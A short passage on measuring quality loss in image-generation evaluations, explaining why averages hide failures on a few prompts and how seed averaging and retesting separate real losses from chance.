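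Even within a group, an average can hide a failure. If 12 of 120 prompts each lose 0.10, the group's average falls by only 0.01. The evaluator should also report the losses at the bottom 10% and 5%, and publish the worst prompts with their images.

Some unaffected prompts will score worse by chance. If the score change for a single image varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.03, the worst of 120 unaffected prompts will typically show a loss of about 0.08. Averaging over ten seeds per prompt reduces this to about 0.02. The evaluator can then retest the worst prompts with fresh seeds, since a loss that came from chance should mostly disappear.
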